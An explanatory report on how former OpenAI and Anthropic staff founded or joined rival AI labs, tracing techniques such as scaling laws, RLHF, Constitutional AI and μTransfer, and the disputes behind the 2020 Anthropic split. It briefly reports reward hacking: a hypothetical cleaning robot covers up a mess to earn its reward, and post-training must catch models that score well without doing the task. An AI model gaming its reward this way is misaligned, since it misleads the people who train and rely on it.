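# How staff leaving OpenAI and Anthropic built rival AI companies, and what they carried with them

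## Why it matters where AI researchers worked before

OpenAI and Anthropic are American companies that develop large AI models, including those behind the assistants ChatGPT and Claude. Both began as labs that gave reducing the dangers of AI as a main reason for building advanced models themselves. Since 2020, their former staff have founded several competing companies and taken senior jobs at others. Anthropic, founded by former OpenAI staff, is the earliest large example.

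These moves complicate a common way of judging whether a safety-motivated lab has done any good, which is to ask whether it behaves better than its rivals. In July 2026, the Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index* (2026) rated nine AI companies. Anthropic came first with a C+, OpenAI and Google DeepMind each received a C, and xAI failed, according to Axios' *AI companies retreat from safety pledges even as capabilities grow* (2026). The seven reviewers graded against absolute standards, so no company's grade depended on another's. But the institute publishes the grades as a ranking to make safety practices "visible and comparable", which encourages readers to judge each company against the others.

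Several companies in that ranking share a history. People leaving OpenAI founded Anthropic, a co-founder of OpenAI founded xAI, and Meta has recruited from OpenAI and Anthropic. The gap between a lab and its rival understates the good the lab did if its former employees made the rival more careful, and can hide a harm if they mostly made the rival more capable. Judging a lab's effect requires estimating what would have happened if it had never existed or had acted differently, which can't be read from a table of existing companies.

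The labs also base some of their own safety decisions on what competitors do. Anthropic wrote in *Core views on AI safety* (2023) that it trained the first version of Claude in spring 2022, kept it for safety research, and began releasing Claude once the gap to the best publicly available systems had narrowed. Three years later, reviewers for the Future of Life Institute criticised Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Meta for weakening or voiding pledges to pause unilaterally near danger thresholds. Some of the four had made their pledges conditional on what competitors do. Former staff who helped a competitor advance may therefore also have loosened the limits that their old lab sets for itself.

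### The companies and the reasons they gave

OpenAI introduced itself on 11 December 2015 as a non-profit research company with no need to generate a financial return (OpenAI, 2015). Its founders wrote that human-level AI could enormously benefit or damage society, and that nobody could predict when it would arrive. They wanted a leading research institution to exist by then that could put a good outcome for everyone above its own interest. In the copy of the announcement posted the same day in *OpenAI Announced* (Conn, 2015), the founders hoped to spread AI as broadly and evenly "as is possible safely". The word "safely" is missing from that sentence on OpenAI's page today.

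The company's tax filings show a similar drift. Gioino (2026), in *OpenAI changed its mission statement 6 times in 9 years*, compared the mission wording year by year. In the 2016 filing, OpenAI wanted to "help the world build safe AI technology". The filing for 2024 contains a single sentence about benefiting all of humanity and does not mention safety. OpenAI says the words changed to serve the same goal, and it still writes about safety elsewhere. The early wording matters most here because the people who left in 2020 had joined an organisation that described itself that way.

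Anthropic dates its founding to the beginning of 2021. That May it announced its first large funding round, $124 million, calling itself an AI safety and research company and promising systems that people could steer, interpret and rely on (Anthropic, 2021). Siblings Dario and Daniela Amodei, both from OpenAI, led the company, and about twelve other former OpenAI researchers had reportedly joined them, according to Tech Brew's *Ex-OpenAI employees create Anthropic, an AI safety and research startup* (2021).

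Anthropic explained its purpose more fully in the 2023 essay. It argued that nobody knows how to train very powerful systems to behave well, and that a race between companies or nations could lead someone to deploy untrustworthy ones. It wrote that a "major reason" for the company's existence was the need to do safety research on frontier models, the most capable general-purpose models of their time, because some dangers might appear only in systems near human level and some safety methods work only on large models. Anthropic conceded that research with a safety motive might speed up the deployment of dangerous technology.

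Four other developers recur in this history.

- xAI is the company that Elon Musk, a co-founder of OpenAI, started in 2023 to build the Grok models; it has since merged with Musk's rocket company SpaceX and took the name SpaceXAI in July 2026, as the Hungarian technology site PCWPlus reported in *Névleg is összeolvadt a SpaceX és az xAi*.
- Safe Superintelligence is the company that Ilya Sutskever, OpenAI's former chief scientist, founded with Daniel Gross and Daniel Levy a month after leaving OpenAI in May 2024, with one goal and one planned product, according to 凤凰网's *Ilya新模型要来了* (2026).
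- Thinking Machines Lab is the company of Mira Murati, formerly OpenAI's chief technology officer, who started it with a group of former OpenAI colleagues after leaving in September 2024.
- Meta's superintelligence group, under Alexandr Wang, is a unit inside an established company, and Meta has spent heavily to fill it with researchers from other labs, as described in Axios' *AI's talent wars have a loyalty problem*.

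In *Pathways to AGI*, Fletcher and Vu Khan (2026) mapped a network of about 60 prominent people and 40 organisations in the field. OpenAI is at the centre, as the origin or destination of more moves than any other organisation. They call this movement "a mechanism of knowledge transfer". They may well be right, but the network alone cannot establish this, because it records relationships such as jobs and not what people learned in them or used afterwards. It also covers people in key leadership roles and leaves out most working engineers.

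### How a frontier model is made, and what nobody writes down

Making a frontier model takes roughly four steps.

1. **Pretraining.** The developer collects a very large body of text, code and other data and trains a model to predict it piece by piece, adjusting billions of internal numbers, the parameters, after each batch of errors. This is the largest training stage.
2. **Post-training.** The developer turns the raw predictor into an assistant or agent. Engineers first fine-tune it on examples of good answers. In reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), people compare pairs of answers, a second model learns to predict their preferences, and the main model trains towards answers that score well. For reasoning models, developers add reinforcement learning on long problems, often ones with answers that a computer can check.
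3. **Testing.** Staff and sometimes outsiders measure what the model can do, whether it could help with something dangerous such as a cyberattack, and whether its safeguards hold.
4. **Release.** The company decides who gets access and under what limits, and usually publishes a system card, a report on the model's abilities, tests and safeguards.

In practice the steps overlap. On 25 May 2026 Musk posted a progress note on a Grok model, which PCWPlus reproduced. He said that training had finished, early evaluations looked good, and fine-tuning was under way. Reinforcement learning would begin within days, and release was two to three weeks off. He also said the team had added a lot of data from Cursor, an AI coding tool. The note covers nearly the whole sequence but would be almost useless to a competitor, because it leaves out how much Cursor data went in and in what form, what the team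 tried first, and which evaluations the team trusted.

Much of what is missing there is tacit knowledge, which people gain by doing the work and nobody has fully written down. It differs from secret knowledge that a company can write down and lock up, such as the exact settings of a training run. The reasons for those settings may exist only in the memories of the few people who argued about them.

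Much of the tacit knowledge in pretraining is about what fails. Researchers try ideas on small models first because a full-sized run costs too much to repeat. They rely on scaling laws, which are patterns found in measurements that predict how a model's error falls as its size, data and computing power grow. In the simplest form, the error is about a × C^(−b), where C is the computing power and researchers estimate a and b from small runs. If b is 0.05, ten times the computing power cuts the error by about 11 percent. Judging which small improvements will still help at a thousand times the scale is much harder than applying the formula, and people who have watched many promising ideas stop working in larger models have an advantage. Companies seldom publish such failures, so a newcomer may pay to discover them again.

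Post-training depends on knowing which data to use in which order, what to tell the people who compare answers, and how to notice that a model has found a way to score well without doing the task. Fletcher and Vu Khan write that people with "hands-on knowledge" of post-training for GPT-4o, a 2024 OpenAI model, gathered at Thinking Machines Lab. Testing also takes skill, because a weak tester can fail to draw out an ability that the model has and then report that the model is safe. The unwritten knowledge needed to release a model is mostly judgement about how much doubt is tolerable.

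Insiders probably hold more unpublished knowledge than they used to, because the labs chose to publish less. In 2015 OpenAI's founders promised to encourage researchers to publish papers and code. In its 2018 Charter, OpenAI said it expected safety and security concerns to reduce its publishing. Anthropic wrote in 2023 that it generally does not publish research that makes models more capable, to avoid speeding up progress. This policy may well slow outsiders down, but it also makes each person who leaves more valuable to a competitor.

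### Techniques, strategies and norms

Staff who leave take different kinds of things with them, which vary in how easily they transfer and how an outsider could detect them.

A **technique** is a way of doing technical work. One example is scaling laws, which Anthropic listed in 2021 among its team's earlier research, along with learning from human preferences and GPT-3, the large language model that OpenAI released in 2020. According to Fletcher and Vu Khan, Anthropic based its own approach to building larger models on the scaling work that Jared Kaplan and colleagues did at OpenAI, so the same analysis guided both companies.

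A **strategy** is a view about what to build, whether to sell it and how open to be. One example is the belief that a lab must build the most advanced systems to make them safe. In its Charter, OpenAI held that it had to be "on the cutting edge of AI capabilities" and that advocacy for policy and safety would not be enough. Five years later Anthropic, led by people who had worked at OpenAI when it adopted the Charter, gave a closely related argument as a major reason for its existence. Both arguments lead to another company at the frontier, but OpenAI's was about its effect on society in general, while Anthropic's was about access to the models that safety researchers need to study.

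A **norm** is an expectation about what a responsible developer should test or disclose. In March 2023 Anthropic said it planned to make public commitments to develop models beyond certain capability thresholds only if it could meet safety standards, and to let an independent organisation evaluate its models. A researcher who has worked under such a rule may come to see it as normal and ask for it at their next employer.

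Techniques probably move between companies most easily. An engineer can apply a better training method in the first month, and the new employer will welcome it. Following a norm takes the employer time and sometimes means giving up a product launch, so the person who brings it needs authority, or at least allies, to get it adopted. If this is right, staff movement would tend to spread capability faster than caution, though this prediction still needs to be checked against the record.

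### Founding, joining and the evidence for transfer

When a firm gains knowledge by recruiting people who acquired it elsewhere, economists and management researchers call it "learning by hiring". They have studied it mainly in other industries, but the term fits Meta well. A recruit there enters a company with its own code, managers and habits, and has to persuade people. Founders, by contrast, choose the first tools, the first colleagues and the rules on publishing, so their earlier experience can shape the whole company. They also tend to leave their old employers in groups. Axios notes that research programmes depend on institutional knowledge and on teams that work together over long periods, so six people who worked on the same system may be able to rebuild it, while someone leaving alone takes only part of what the team knows.

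None of this shows that a particular practice did move with a particular person. To count as good evidence of transfer, a case should meet four conditions:

1. The practice existed at the old employer.
2. It was absent at the new one.
3. It appeared there after the person arrived.
4. It was not already public, so the new employer could not simply have read about it.

Few cases will pass all four tests. Scaling laws at Anthropic fail the publicity test, because the researchers published their results in January 2020, while still at OpenAI, and any competitor could use them. They surely knew more than they published, and that knowledge may have been very valuable, but outsiders cannot see it. Post-training at Thinking Machines Lab passes the publicity test, because OpenAI never published its full recipe for GPT-4o, but an outsider cannot easily check whether the new company uses anything like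 it. Lawsuits occasionally reveal such information. Axios reports that Apple is suing OpenAI over an alleged, still unproven attempt to draw confidential information out of prospective hires.

The requirement that a practice was absent beforehand is always met when former staff found a new company, so it tells us nothing about their influence. A better check is to compare the company with start-ups of the same period whose founders came from elsewhere. Mistral, the French developer whose three founders came from Google DeepMind and Meta, is one candidate. If Mistral adopted the same practice at about the same time, the other company's founders' years at OpenAI explain little.

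It is also hard to tell whether a new hire brought a norm to a company, because companies adopt norms in public and often for a shared reason. The Future of Life Institute found that Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind, Meta and xAI had all published and updated fuller safety frameworks as American and European compliance deadlines approached. These frameworks are the companies' rules for testing models for severe dangers and acting on the results. Even if a former Anthropic employee joined one of the other companies shortly before its framework came out, the law could be the whole explanation. Timing is useful evidence only alongside a comparison with companies that faced the same deadlines and hired nobody from Anthropic.

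The conditions detect copying, so they also miss a company's influence on people who leave to do the opposite, as some do. Safe Superintelligence set out to avoid frequent product updates and the race up the model rankings, according to 凤凰网, and it still had no product in July 2026, as Dina noted in *Nvidia invests in Sutskever's SSI to 10x its compute* (2026). Sutskever had just left OpenAI, which was already selling ChatGPT to the public and releasing new models often. If the new company's plan was a reaction to that, then OpenAI shaped it, but a search for shared practices would not detect that influence. The evidence has to come from what founders wrote and said about why they left.

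## 2015 to 2021: from Google Brain to OpenAI, and from OpenAI to Anthropic

OpenAI had itself hired from an older lab, Google Brain, which was then Google's main group for research on large neural networks. Ilya Sutskever, OpenAI's first research director, came from there. According to Fletcher and Vu Khan, Dario Amodei joined Google Brain in October 2015 and left for OpenAI in July 2016. Chris Olah, who studies what happens inside neural networks, worked at Google Brain from 2015 to 2018 and then moved to OpenAI.

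Most of the nine researchers and engineers whom OpenAI named in December 2015 came from outside Google Brain, including John Schulman from Berkeley, Andrej Karpathy from Stanford and Greg Brockman from the payments company Stripe. Fletcher and Vu Khan's description of OpenAI as "substantially constituted from Google Brain" is therefore too strong for the founding team.

Some of the safety research that people later associated with OpenAI, and then with Anthropic, began at Google. In June 2016, a few weeks before Amodei left Google for OpenAI, he and Olah published *Concrete Problems in AI Safety* with four co-authors, including Schulman, who was already at OpenAI, and Paul Christiano, who joined OpenAI soon afterwards. The paper lists practical ways in which a trained system can go wrong, such as a cleaning robot earning its reward by covering up a mess.

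The most important technology OpenAI adopted from Google came from a published paper rather than from new hires. In June 2017, eight researchers, most of them at Google, published *Attention Is All You Need*, which introduced the transformer, a neural network that processes all the words of a passage together. Within a year, Alec Radford and colleagues at OpenAI had built the first GPT model on the transformer, before any of the eight had joined the company.

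### The people who left in 2020

Fletcher and Vu Khan name eight founders of Anthropic. Dario Amodei was OpenAI's vice-president of research, and Daniela Amodei its vice-president of safety and policy. Tom Brown and Ben Mann were the first two names on the paper that introduced GPT-3. Jared Kaplan, a physicist from Johns Hopkins University, and Sam McCandlish had worked on scaling laws. Jack Clark led policy work, and Olah worked on interpretability, the study of how a network arrives at its outputs.

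The sources disagree on some details. Fletcher and Vu Khan write that the founders had spent two to four years at OpenAI, but by their own dates Dario Amodei had spent almost four and a half years there. The EA Forum, a discussion site of the effective altruism movement, dates the founding to May 2021, when the company announced its first funding round. The number of founders has changed too. The cover of Anthropic's *Form S-1* (2026), the document it filed before selling shares to the public, mentions seven co-founders, the Amodeis and five others. Dina (2026), in *Ben Mann is missing from the seven founders who will control Anthropic*, reported that the company still considers it fair to call Mann a co-founder.

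The OpenAI staff who left to found Anthropic planned their exit as a group. Kevin Roose described it in The Atlantic in September 2026 after interviewing more than 150 people. According to 量子位's retelling, *好多瓜！Altman与Dario闹掰内幕给我看爽了* (2026), seven senior staff used a private Slack channel to discuss which researchers to take, where to find money and how many graphics chips they would need. The two sides then discussed how many OpenAI employees could follow, how long the companies would avoid recruiting from each other, and whether the departing staff could take internal research material, so both sides probably thought the unpublished material had some value.

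During an all-staff video meeting in December 2020, OpenAI removed the seven from the call, closed their email and Slack accounts, and remotely locked their laptops. This would have stopped them from copying files afterwards, but they still had whatever they remembered.

### The reasons they gave

In a friendly public notice on 29 December 2020, OpenAI wrote that Amodei and a handful of colleagues were planning a project that would probably focus less on products and more on research. In 2024 Amodei told the podcaster Lex Fridman that the disagreement had been about how to commercialise the technology. He said the group had not left over OpenAI's deal with Microsoft or over commercialisation as such, and that he had helped to commercialise GPT-3 himself.

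Roose's sources gave a harsher account, which 龙 retells in *一场改变AI格局的决裂！OpenAI与Anthropic的隐秘恩怨往事*. They said Amodei did resent OpenAI's commercial turn and came to see Sam Altman, its chief executive, as a two-faced manipulator. During GPT-3's private test, Altman gave Amodei a list of approved customers, and Amodei later said he had discovered a longer one. The two also clashed over a promise in OpenAI's Charter to stop competing with a safer project that came close to artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI at about human level, and to start helping it. Amodei wanted to deny Microsoft a veto over any merger the promise might require, but Altman told him Microsoft would not agree.

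An earlier dispute was about OpenAI's dealings with governments. In late 2017, as Elon Musk was withdrawing his funding, OpenAI's leaders discussed what some of them called the "Countries Plan". According to Roose's sources, Brockman and Sutskever proposed auctioning rights to future AGI among major powers. The Wall Street Journal's account, republished by To Vima, says the idea came from a presentation by an adviser Amodei had hired. The adviser had proposed that OpenAI help companies and governments coordinate, and Brockman saw this as a way to raise money. Amodei warned in an email that December that the plan could worsen an arms race. OpenAI says it briefly considered becoming an international project and never considered selling AGI to any country. Amodei stayed for three more years, so the episode does more to explain his distrust than the timing of his exit.

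Keach Hagey and Berber Jin of the Journal also report disputes over power and credit. Amodei kept Brockman off the language-model project and felt that OpenAI's leaders understated his own role. Altman once accused the Amodei siblings of encouraging colleagues to complain about him to the board, which they denied. Altman remembers accusing them only of "political behavior". When Altman visited Amodei in late 2020 to ask him to stay, Amodei said he would have to report directly to the board and could not work with Brockman.

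These terms are consistent with a sincere concern about safety as well as a struggle over rank, since someone who thinks that untrustworthy managers are building a dangerous technology would also ask for a different reporting line. In his final weeks at OpenAI, Amodei wrote a memo that contrasted "market" companies, which improve the world by selling products, with "public-good" companies, which do safety research and address the dangers and opportunities of AGI. He proposed a mix of 75 percent public good and 25 percent market. Fletcher and Vu Khan's statement that the founders all left over safety is therefore incomplete, though it is probably right about what many of them believed.

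### Scaling laws

In 2017 Amodei wrote a 26-page internal essay, "Big Blob of Compute", in which, according to 龙, he argued that machine intelligence is essentially a function of scale. He has said he first noticed the pattern in speech recognition, while working at the Chinese company Baidu. In January 2020 Kaplan, McCandlish and colleagues measured this pattern in language models in *Scaling Laws for Neural Language Models*.

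They trained transformers of many sizes, up to about 1.5 billion parameters, and recorded each model's loss. To calculate the loss, they took the probability that the model had given to each piece of text that actually came next, and averaged the negative logarithms. A model that predicted every piece with certainty would have a loss of zero. When neither data nor training time held the model back, the loss L depended on the number of parameters N as follows:

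L(N) = (8.8 × 10¹³ / N)^0.076

Increasing the number of parameters tenfold cuts the loss by about 16 percent (10^(−0.076) ≈ 0.84). The predicted loss is 2.30 for a model with 1.5 billion parameters and 1.93 for one with 15 billion. The typical probability (geometric mean) assigned to the correct next piece rises from about 10 to about 14 percent. Halving the loss would take roughly 9,000 times as many parameters.

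Each step brings a modest, predictable improvement, although the formula doesn't predict which abilities will appear at a given loss. OpenAI then trained GPT-3 with 175 billion parameters, more than a hundred times as many as GPT-2.

In December 2017, before Kaplan's paper, Joel Hestness and colleagues at Baidu published similar power laws for several kinds of task. The OpenAI team also made a serious mistake about how to use its own measurements. It advised that a lab with ten times the computing power should make its model about 5.5 times larger and use only 1.8 times the data. In 2022 Jordan Hoffmann and colleagues at DeepMind found that both should grow by the same factor, about 3.2. Their 70-billion-parameter model beat GPT-3. Anyone who took OpenAI's rule to a new company in 2021 also took the mistake, and DeepMind's correction was available to everyone.

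### Reinforcement learning from human feedback

RLHF trains a system towards a goal that people can recognise but cannot write as a formula. Christiano, Jan Leike, Brown and colleagues at OpenAI and DeepMind introduced the modern version in *Deep Reinforcement Learning from Human Preferences* (2017). In one experiment, a simulated robot learned to do a backflip from about 900 human judgements, which took a person less than an hour to give.

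For a language model, the process begins with preference collection, in which people choose the better of two answers to the same prompt. People generally find this easier than scoring each answer, and their choices are easier to compare than scores.

Engineers then train the second network, the reward model, to give each answer a score r. They assume that the chance of a person preferring answer A to answer B is

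P(A preferred to B) = 1 / (1 + e^(−(r_A − r_B)))

When two answers have equal scores, each has a 50 percent chance of being preferred. A lead of one point raises the higher-scoring answer's chance to 73 percent, and a lead of two raises it to 88. Training adjusts the scores to make the choices people made as probable as possible. The reward model can then judge new answers without a person.

In policy training, the last stage, a reinforcement-learning algorithm makes high-scoring answers more likely ("policy" is the technical word for the model that acts). The reward model is imperfect, so a language model trained on its score alone may drift into strange text that the reward model happens to overrate. Engineers therefore maximise

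r(x, y) − β · log( π(y|x) / π₀(y|x) )

where x is the prompt, y the answer, π(y|x) the probability that the current model gives to the answer, and π₀(y|x) the probability it had before this stage. The second term is a penalty for moving away from the original model, and β sets its strength.

Small errors in this loop can have large effects. Daniel Ziegler and colleagues at OpenAI applied the method to GPT-2 in *Fine-Tuning Language Models from Human Preferences* (2019). The paper describes how a bug reversed the sign of the reward while they slept. By the time they noticed, the model was producing the sexually explicit text that their human judges had rated lowest.

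Christiano is the first author of the 2017 paper. Schulman is not one of its authors, although Fletcher and Vu Khan call him the primary architect of RLHF. Schulman led the development of proximal policy optimisation, the algorithm that OpenAI later used for the policy stage.

### Who carried which method

Comparing author lists gives a rough idea of whose experience reached Anthropic. Its first paper on language models was *A General Language Assistant as a Laboratory for Alignment* (December 2021), and its first full account of RLHF was *Training a Helpful and Harmless Assistant* (April 2022). For each of five OpenAI papers, the table counts the authors who also signed both Anthropic papers. The fifth is *Learning to Summarize from Human Feedback* (2020), by Nisan Stiennon and colleagues.

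| OpenAI paper | Authors | Also on both Anthropic papers |
|---|---|---|
| Human preferences (2017, with DeepMind) | 6 | 2: Brown, Dario Amodei |
| Fine-tuning from preferences (2019) | 8 | 2: Brown, Dario Amodei |
| Scaling laws (2020) | 10 | 5: Kaplan, McCandlish, Henighan, Brown, Dario Amodei |
| GPT-3 (2020) | 31 | 8: the same five, with Mann, Askell and Clark |
| Summarising from feedback (2020) | 9 | 1: Dario Amodei |

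Half of the scaling-law team went to Anthropic, including its two leading authors, but most of the people who had done the detailed work on RLHF for language did not. Christiano left to found a separate research organisation, while Long Ouyang and Jeff Wu stayed at OpenAI and in 2022 led the paper on InstructGPT, the RLHF-trained model that preceded ChatGPT. Amanda Askell is a partial exception. She is a co-author of the InstructGPT paper, for work she did before leaving OpenAI, and the first author of Anthropic's 2021 paper. Anthropic therefore seems to have inherited more experience of pretraining than of post-training, though authorship is a crude measure because a senior author may have supervised a method without running it.

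Like scaling laws, RLHF fails one of the four conditions for evidence of transfer, because OpenAI had already published the method. Interpretability fails the same condition. Olah published work on it at Google, then at OpenAI, and in December 2021 at Anthropic, each time with a largely new group of colleagues. Readers could have learned the methods from the published work, but the research programme seems to have moved with Olah.

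### What the papers left out

A company could build a large language model from published papers. AI21 Labs, an Israeli company whose founders had not worked at OpenAI, released one with 178 billion parameters in August 2021, slightly larger than GPT-3. The largest model in Anthropic's paper that December had 52 billion, so Anthropic's OpenAI veterans gave it no visible advantage over AI21 in model size.

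A model's size, however, depends mostly on how much money a company is willing to spend, and it is a poor guide to quality. Meta's attempt to match GPT-3 gives a better idea of the training problems that the GPT-3 paper barely covers. Meta's researchers published their logbook in May 2022, along with the resulting model, OPT-175B. In about two months of training, hardware failures forced at least 35 manual restarts, and the team had to replace more than 100 machines. The loss also rose sharply several times, and the engineers had to go back to an earlier copy of the model and change the settings. Brown, Mann and their colleagues had already trained a model of that size, on a Microsoft supercomputer with some ten thousand graphics chips. They presumably knew which problems to expect, which may have saved Anthropic months and a good deal of money.

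They also had a record that investors could judge. According to the EA Forum, Skype co-founder Jaan Tallinn led Anthropic's $124 million round, and Facebook co-founder Dustin Moskovitz and former Google chief executive Eric Schmidt took part. Anthropic had no product, so the investors were paying mainly for the team and its purpose. Its members had also worked together before, so they could start without settling whether scaling was worth the expense. None of these advantages is a secret technique, and the four-part test would not detect them.

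### What Anthropic did differently

Anthropic's best-known change to the inherited methods came in December 2022, when Yuntao Bai and colleagues published *Constitutional AI*. Ordinary RLHF requires people to read and compare many harmful answers, and the rules behind their choices remain implicit in the data. Bai's team wrote the rules down as a short list of principles. In the first stage, a model answers a harmful request, criticises its answer using one of the principles, and rewrites it. Engineers then train the model on the rewritten answers. In the second stage, a model compares pairs of answers according to the principles, and its choices replace the human ones in training for harmlessness. The team still used human choices to train for helpfulness.

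OpenAI had no such method when the founders left. Anthropic invented it by building on a technique from OpenAI, and published it, so other developers could adopt it without hiring anyone.

Anthropic's founders also chose a different legal form from OpenAI's. OpenAI had begun as a non-profit and in 2019 added a for-profit arm, which limited investors' returns and received $1 billion from Microsoft. Anthropic is a public benefit corporation, which by law must balance its shareholders' financial interests against a stated public purpose and the interests of the people it affects. It later added a Long-Term Benefit Trust, whose members have no financial stake in the company. According to Anthropic, the trust can generally elect and remove a majority of the directors.

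This looks like a response to the argument about Microsoft's veto, although the founders' motives for each provision are not recorded in that much detail. When Anthropic went public, the seven founders, who had distrusted OpenAI's leadership, kept a great deal of control for themselves. A company they own received 50.1 percent of the votes on most shareholder matters, other than the election of the trust's directors. Mowshowitz (2026), in *Anthropic Files Its S-1*, concluded that the founders and employees together can overrule the trust, and that the trust looks more like a body for good governance than for AI safety.

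### Whether the split sped up the race

In Fletcher and Vu Khan's reading, Anthropic kept up a serious programme of safety research and contributed independently to the field's understanding of large models, but it also intensified the competition its founders had partly hoped to moderate.

The most specific evidence for acceleration concerns ChatGPT, which OpenAI released while Anthropic was still holding back the first version of Claude. Reuters' *Anthropic v. OpenAI* (2026), as carried by Daily Sabah, cites four people familiar with the events. They said rumours of Anthropic's chatbot reached Altman in mid-November 2022, and that he told staff to get a competing product ready as fast as possible. OpenAI released ChatGPT about two weeks later, on 30 November. Its managers had earlier considered launching an assistant with GPT-4 in March 2023.

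If the account is right, having a competitor led OpenAI to release ChatGPT three or four months earlier, even though Anthropic was holding Claude back. But OpenAI staff were already building a "super-assistant", and Schulman was reportedly working separately on a chat interface, so OpenAI would very probably have launched something similar anyway. Semafor raises the possibility that Claude might have had ChatGPT's success if Anthropic had released it widely first. In that case, the boom would have started even earlier, and Anthropic's restraint in 2022 did delay it.

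Some critics argue more broadly that the founders had sped up the field before they left OpenAI, by building GPT-3 and publishing the scaling laws. They have a good case. Geoffrey Irving, a safety researcher who moved from OpenAI to DeepMind in October 2019, circulated a memo there in favour of scaling language models, and GPT-3 then led DeepMind to put more resources into them. But this criticism concerns the founders' work at OpenAI, and would apply even if Anthropic had never existed.

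The split probably left the field with more safety researchers at frontier labs than a single company would have employed, but the increase was smaller than the number working at Anthropic, because some of them came from OpenAI. Fletcher and Vu Khan argue that departures of this kind concentrate safety research outside the largest lab, where it has limited direct effect on OpenAI's models. OpenAI did replace some of the people it lost. Leike joined from DeepMind in January 2021 and helped lead the InstructGPT work, then moved to Anthropic in 2024.

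Anthropic became a strong competitor to OpenAI. Around late 2024, according to Daily Sabah, Amodei moved researchers onto reasoning models after seeing OpenAI's early success with them. A year later, the success of Anthropic's coding tool led OpenAI to put more people and money into its own. 钛媒体's *硅谷最昂贵的一场分手* put Anthropic's market value at about $1.27 trillion at the close of its first day on the Nasdaq, 19 November 2026.

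Up to 2022, Anthropic's founding probably did more to speed up product releases than to advance what the models could do. The most realistic alternative is that Amodei and the others stayed at OpenAI, as Altman asked in late 2020. Amodei had argued there for scaling language models as fast as possible while delaying their release, so a united OpenAI might have built equally capable models just as soon, with less pressure to sell them.

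## 2023 onwards: xAI's founding team and its later hires

Elon Musk, a co-founder of OpenAI, led xAI, but most of its researchers came from elsewhere, whereas Anthropic's founders had worked together at OpenAI for years. Musk announced xAI on 12 July 2023, less than four months after signing an open letter that called for a pause in training the most powerful models. According to BTW Media, he wanted a rival to OpenAI that would be safer because it was curious about the universe.

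Musk left OpenAI's board in February 2018, four months before OpenAI published its first GPT model. He had helped fund and govern the organisation, but he took no part in the work on scaling laws, GPT-3 or RLHF for language models. His history with OpenAI helps explain why xAI exists, but any OpenAI methods that reached xAI through people would have come with the researchers he hired.

xAI (2023) presented a team of eleven besides Musk. The table combines the employment histories in a staff list that Fortune (2023) published that November with the departures reported in The Next Web's *All 11 xAI co-founders have now reportedly left Elon Musk's AI company* (2026) and by Fortune (2026).

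| Founder | Earlier employers | Left xAI |
|---|---|---|
| Kyle Kosic | OpenAI | April 2024 |
| Christian Szegedy | Google | February 2025 |
| Igor Babuschkin | DeepMind, OpenAI, DeepMind again | August 2025 |
| Greg Yang | Microsoft | January 2026 |
| Tony Wu | Google | February 2026 |
| Jimmy Ba | University of Toronto | February 2026 |
| Toby Pohlen | DeepMind | February or March 2026 |
| Zihang Dai | Google | February or March 2026 |
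| Guodong Zhang | University of Toronto | March 2026 |
| Manuel Kroiss | Google, DeepMind | March 2026 |
| Ross Nordeen | Tesla | March 2026 |

Two of the eleven had worked at OpenAI, but only Kosic came straight from there. None came from Anthropic. Their most recent employers were DeepMind (three), other parts of Google (three), the University of Toronto (two), and OpenAI, Microsoft and Tesla (one each). Google's share may be larger, because Fortune (2023) wrote at the launch that a majority of the twelve men, Musk included, had worked at Google or DeepMind in some capacity, and the table shows only six.

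### Babuschkin and Kosic

According to Fletcher and Vu Khan, Babuschkin worked at DeepMind from 2017 to 2020, at OpenAI from November 2020 to March 2022, and at DeepMind again until 2023. He joined OpenAI a month before it locked out Dario Amodei's group and left eight months before ChatGPT came out.

At OpenAI he had co-authored the 2021 paper on Codex, a model that writes computer programs. At DeepMind he had helped develop AlphaCode, which SiliconANGLE's *Personalized AI startup River AI raises $1.1B* (2026) describes as the first coding AI to perform competitively in a programming contest. Fletcher and Vu Khan trace his experience to the game-playing systems AlphaGo and AlphaZero, but his best-known work on games was AlphaStar, which played StarCraft II.

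The clearest technical connection between OpenAI and xAI is a method called μTransfer, which Yang, Babuschkin and colleagues at Microsoft and OpenAI published in March 2022. It addresses the problem of carrying lessons from small models to large ones. Before training, engineers must choose a learning rate, which sets how far each step changes the model's parameters. The best value normally shifts as a network gets wider, so a value found on a small model can ruin a large one. μTransfer rescales the starting parameters and the learning rates so that the best settings stay roughly the same. For the inner layers, with the common training algorithm Adam, the rule is

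η(n) = η(n₀) × n₀ / n

where n₀ is the width of the small model, n the width of the large one, and η the learning rate. A network 16 times as wide uses a sixteenth of the rate. The team tuned a model of 40 million parameters and used the results to train one of 6.7 billion. The tuning cost only 7 percent as much computing power as the large model's pretraining.

Greg Yang and Igor Babuschkin, who co-wrote the μTransfer paper, later helped to found xAI. Like scaling laws and RLHF, μTransfer had already been published, so any competitor could learn about it without hiring them.

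Kosic worked at OpenAI from April 2021 until spring 2023, so he was there for the release of ChatGPT and GPT-4. *One of the original employees at Elon Musk's xAI has left* (Mathews, 2024) described slides that xAI had shown to investors. They featured him prominently as a reliability engineer and data scientist who worked on automation and distributed computing. xAI announced the resulting $6 billion round about a month after he left. He had spent less than a year at xAI and returned to OpenAI.

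His work involved the kind of practical knowledge that Meta's OPT logbook shows to be valuable. When xAI announced Grok in November 2023, it listed ways graphics chips fail during training, including loose connections, degraded memory and randomly flipped bits, and said it had built software to detect and handle such failures automatically. Kosic may well have brought some of this knowledge from OpenAI.

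xAI's software looks more like Google's than OpenAI's, though. The founders built the training system on JAX, a Google programming library that DeepMind also used, because most of them already knew it. OpenAI had standardised on PyTorch, which came from Facebook.

### How xAI caught up

xAI released Grok to a small group of users less than four months after announcing itself. It reported that the underlying model, Grok-1, scored 73 percent on MMLU, a multiple-choice test of academic knowledge. GPT-3.5, the model behind the first ChatGPT, had scored 70 percent and GPT-4 86. In March 2024 xAI released Grok-1's weights. The model had 314 billion parameters, divided partly into eight groups called experts, of which two process each piece of text.

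People from other labs founded Mistral at about the same time as xAI, and in December 2023 it released Mixtral, which, like Grok-1, uses two of eight experts at a time. Mixtral scored about 71 percent on the same test with 47 billion parameters, less than a sixth as many as Grok-1. Google researchers had published this type of design years earlier. Babuschkin and Kosic may have saved xAI some months, but a new company could evidently reach this level without founders from OpenAI.

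After Grok-1, xAI relied increasingly on hardware. In September 2024 Musk announced that Colossus, a Memphis data centre with 100,000 graphics chips, was running 122 days after work on it began. That puts the start in early May, after Kosic had left, so the expertise more likely came from Nordeen, who had built supercomputing capacity at Tesla. Fletcher and Vu Khan suspect that SpaceX's engineering experience also helped. A second data centre, Colossus II, took 91 days. Together, the two provide about a gigawatt of computing capacity, according to *xAI burned $6.4B last year* (2026).

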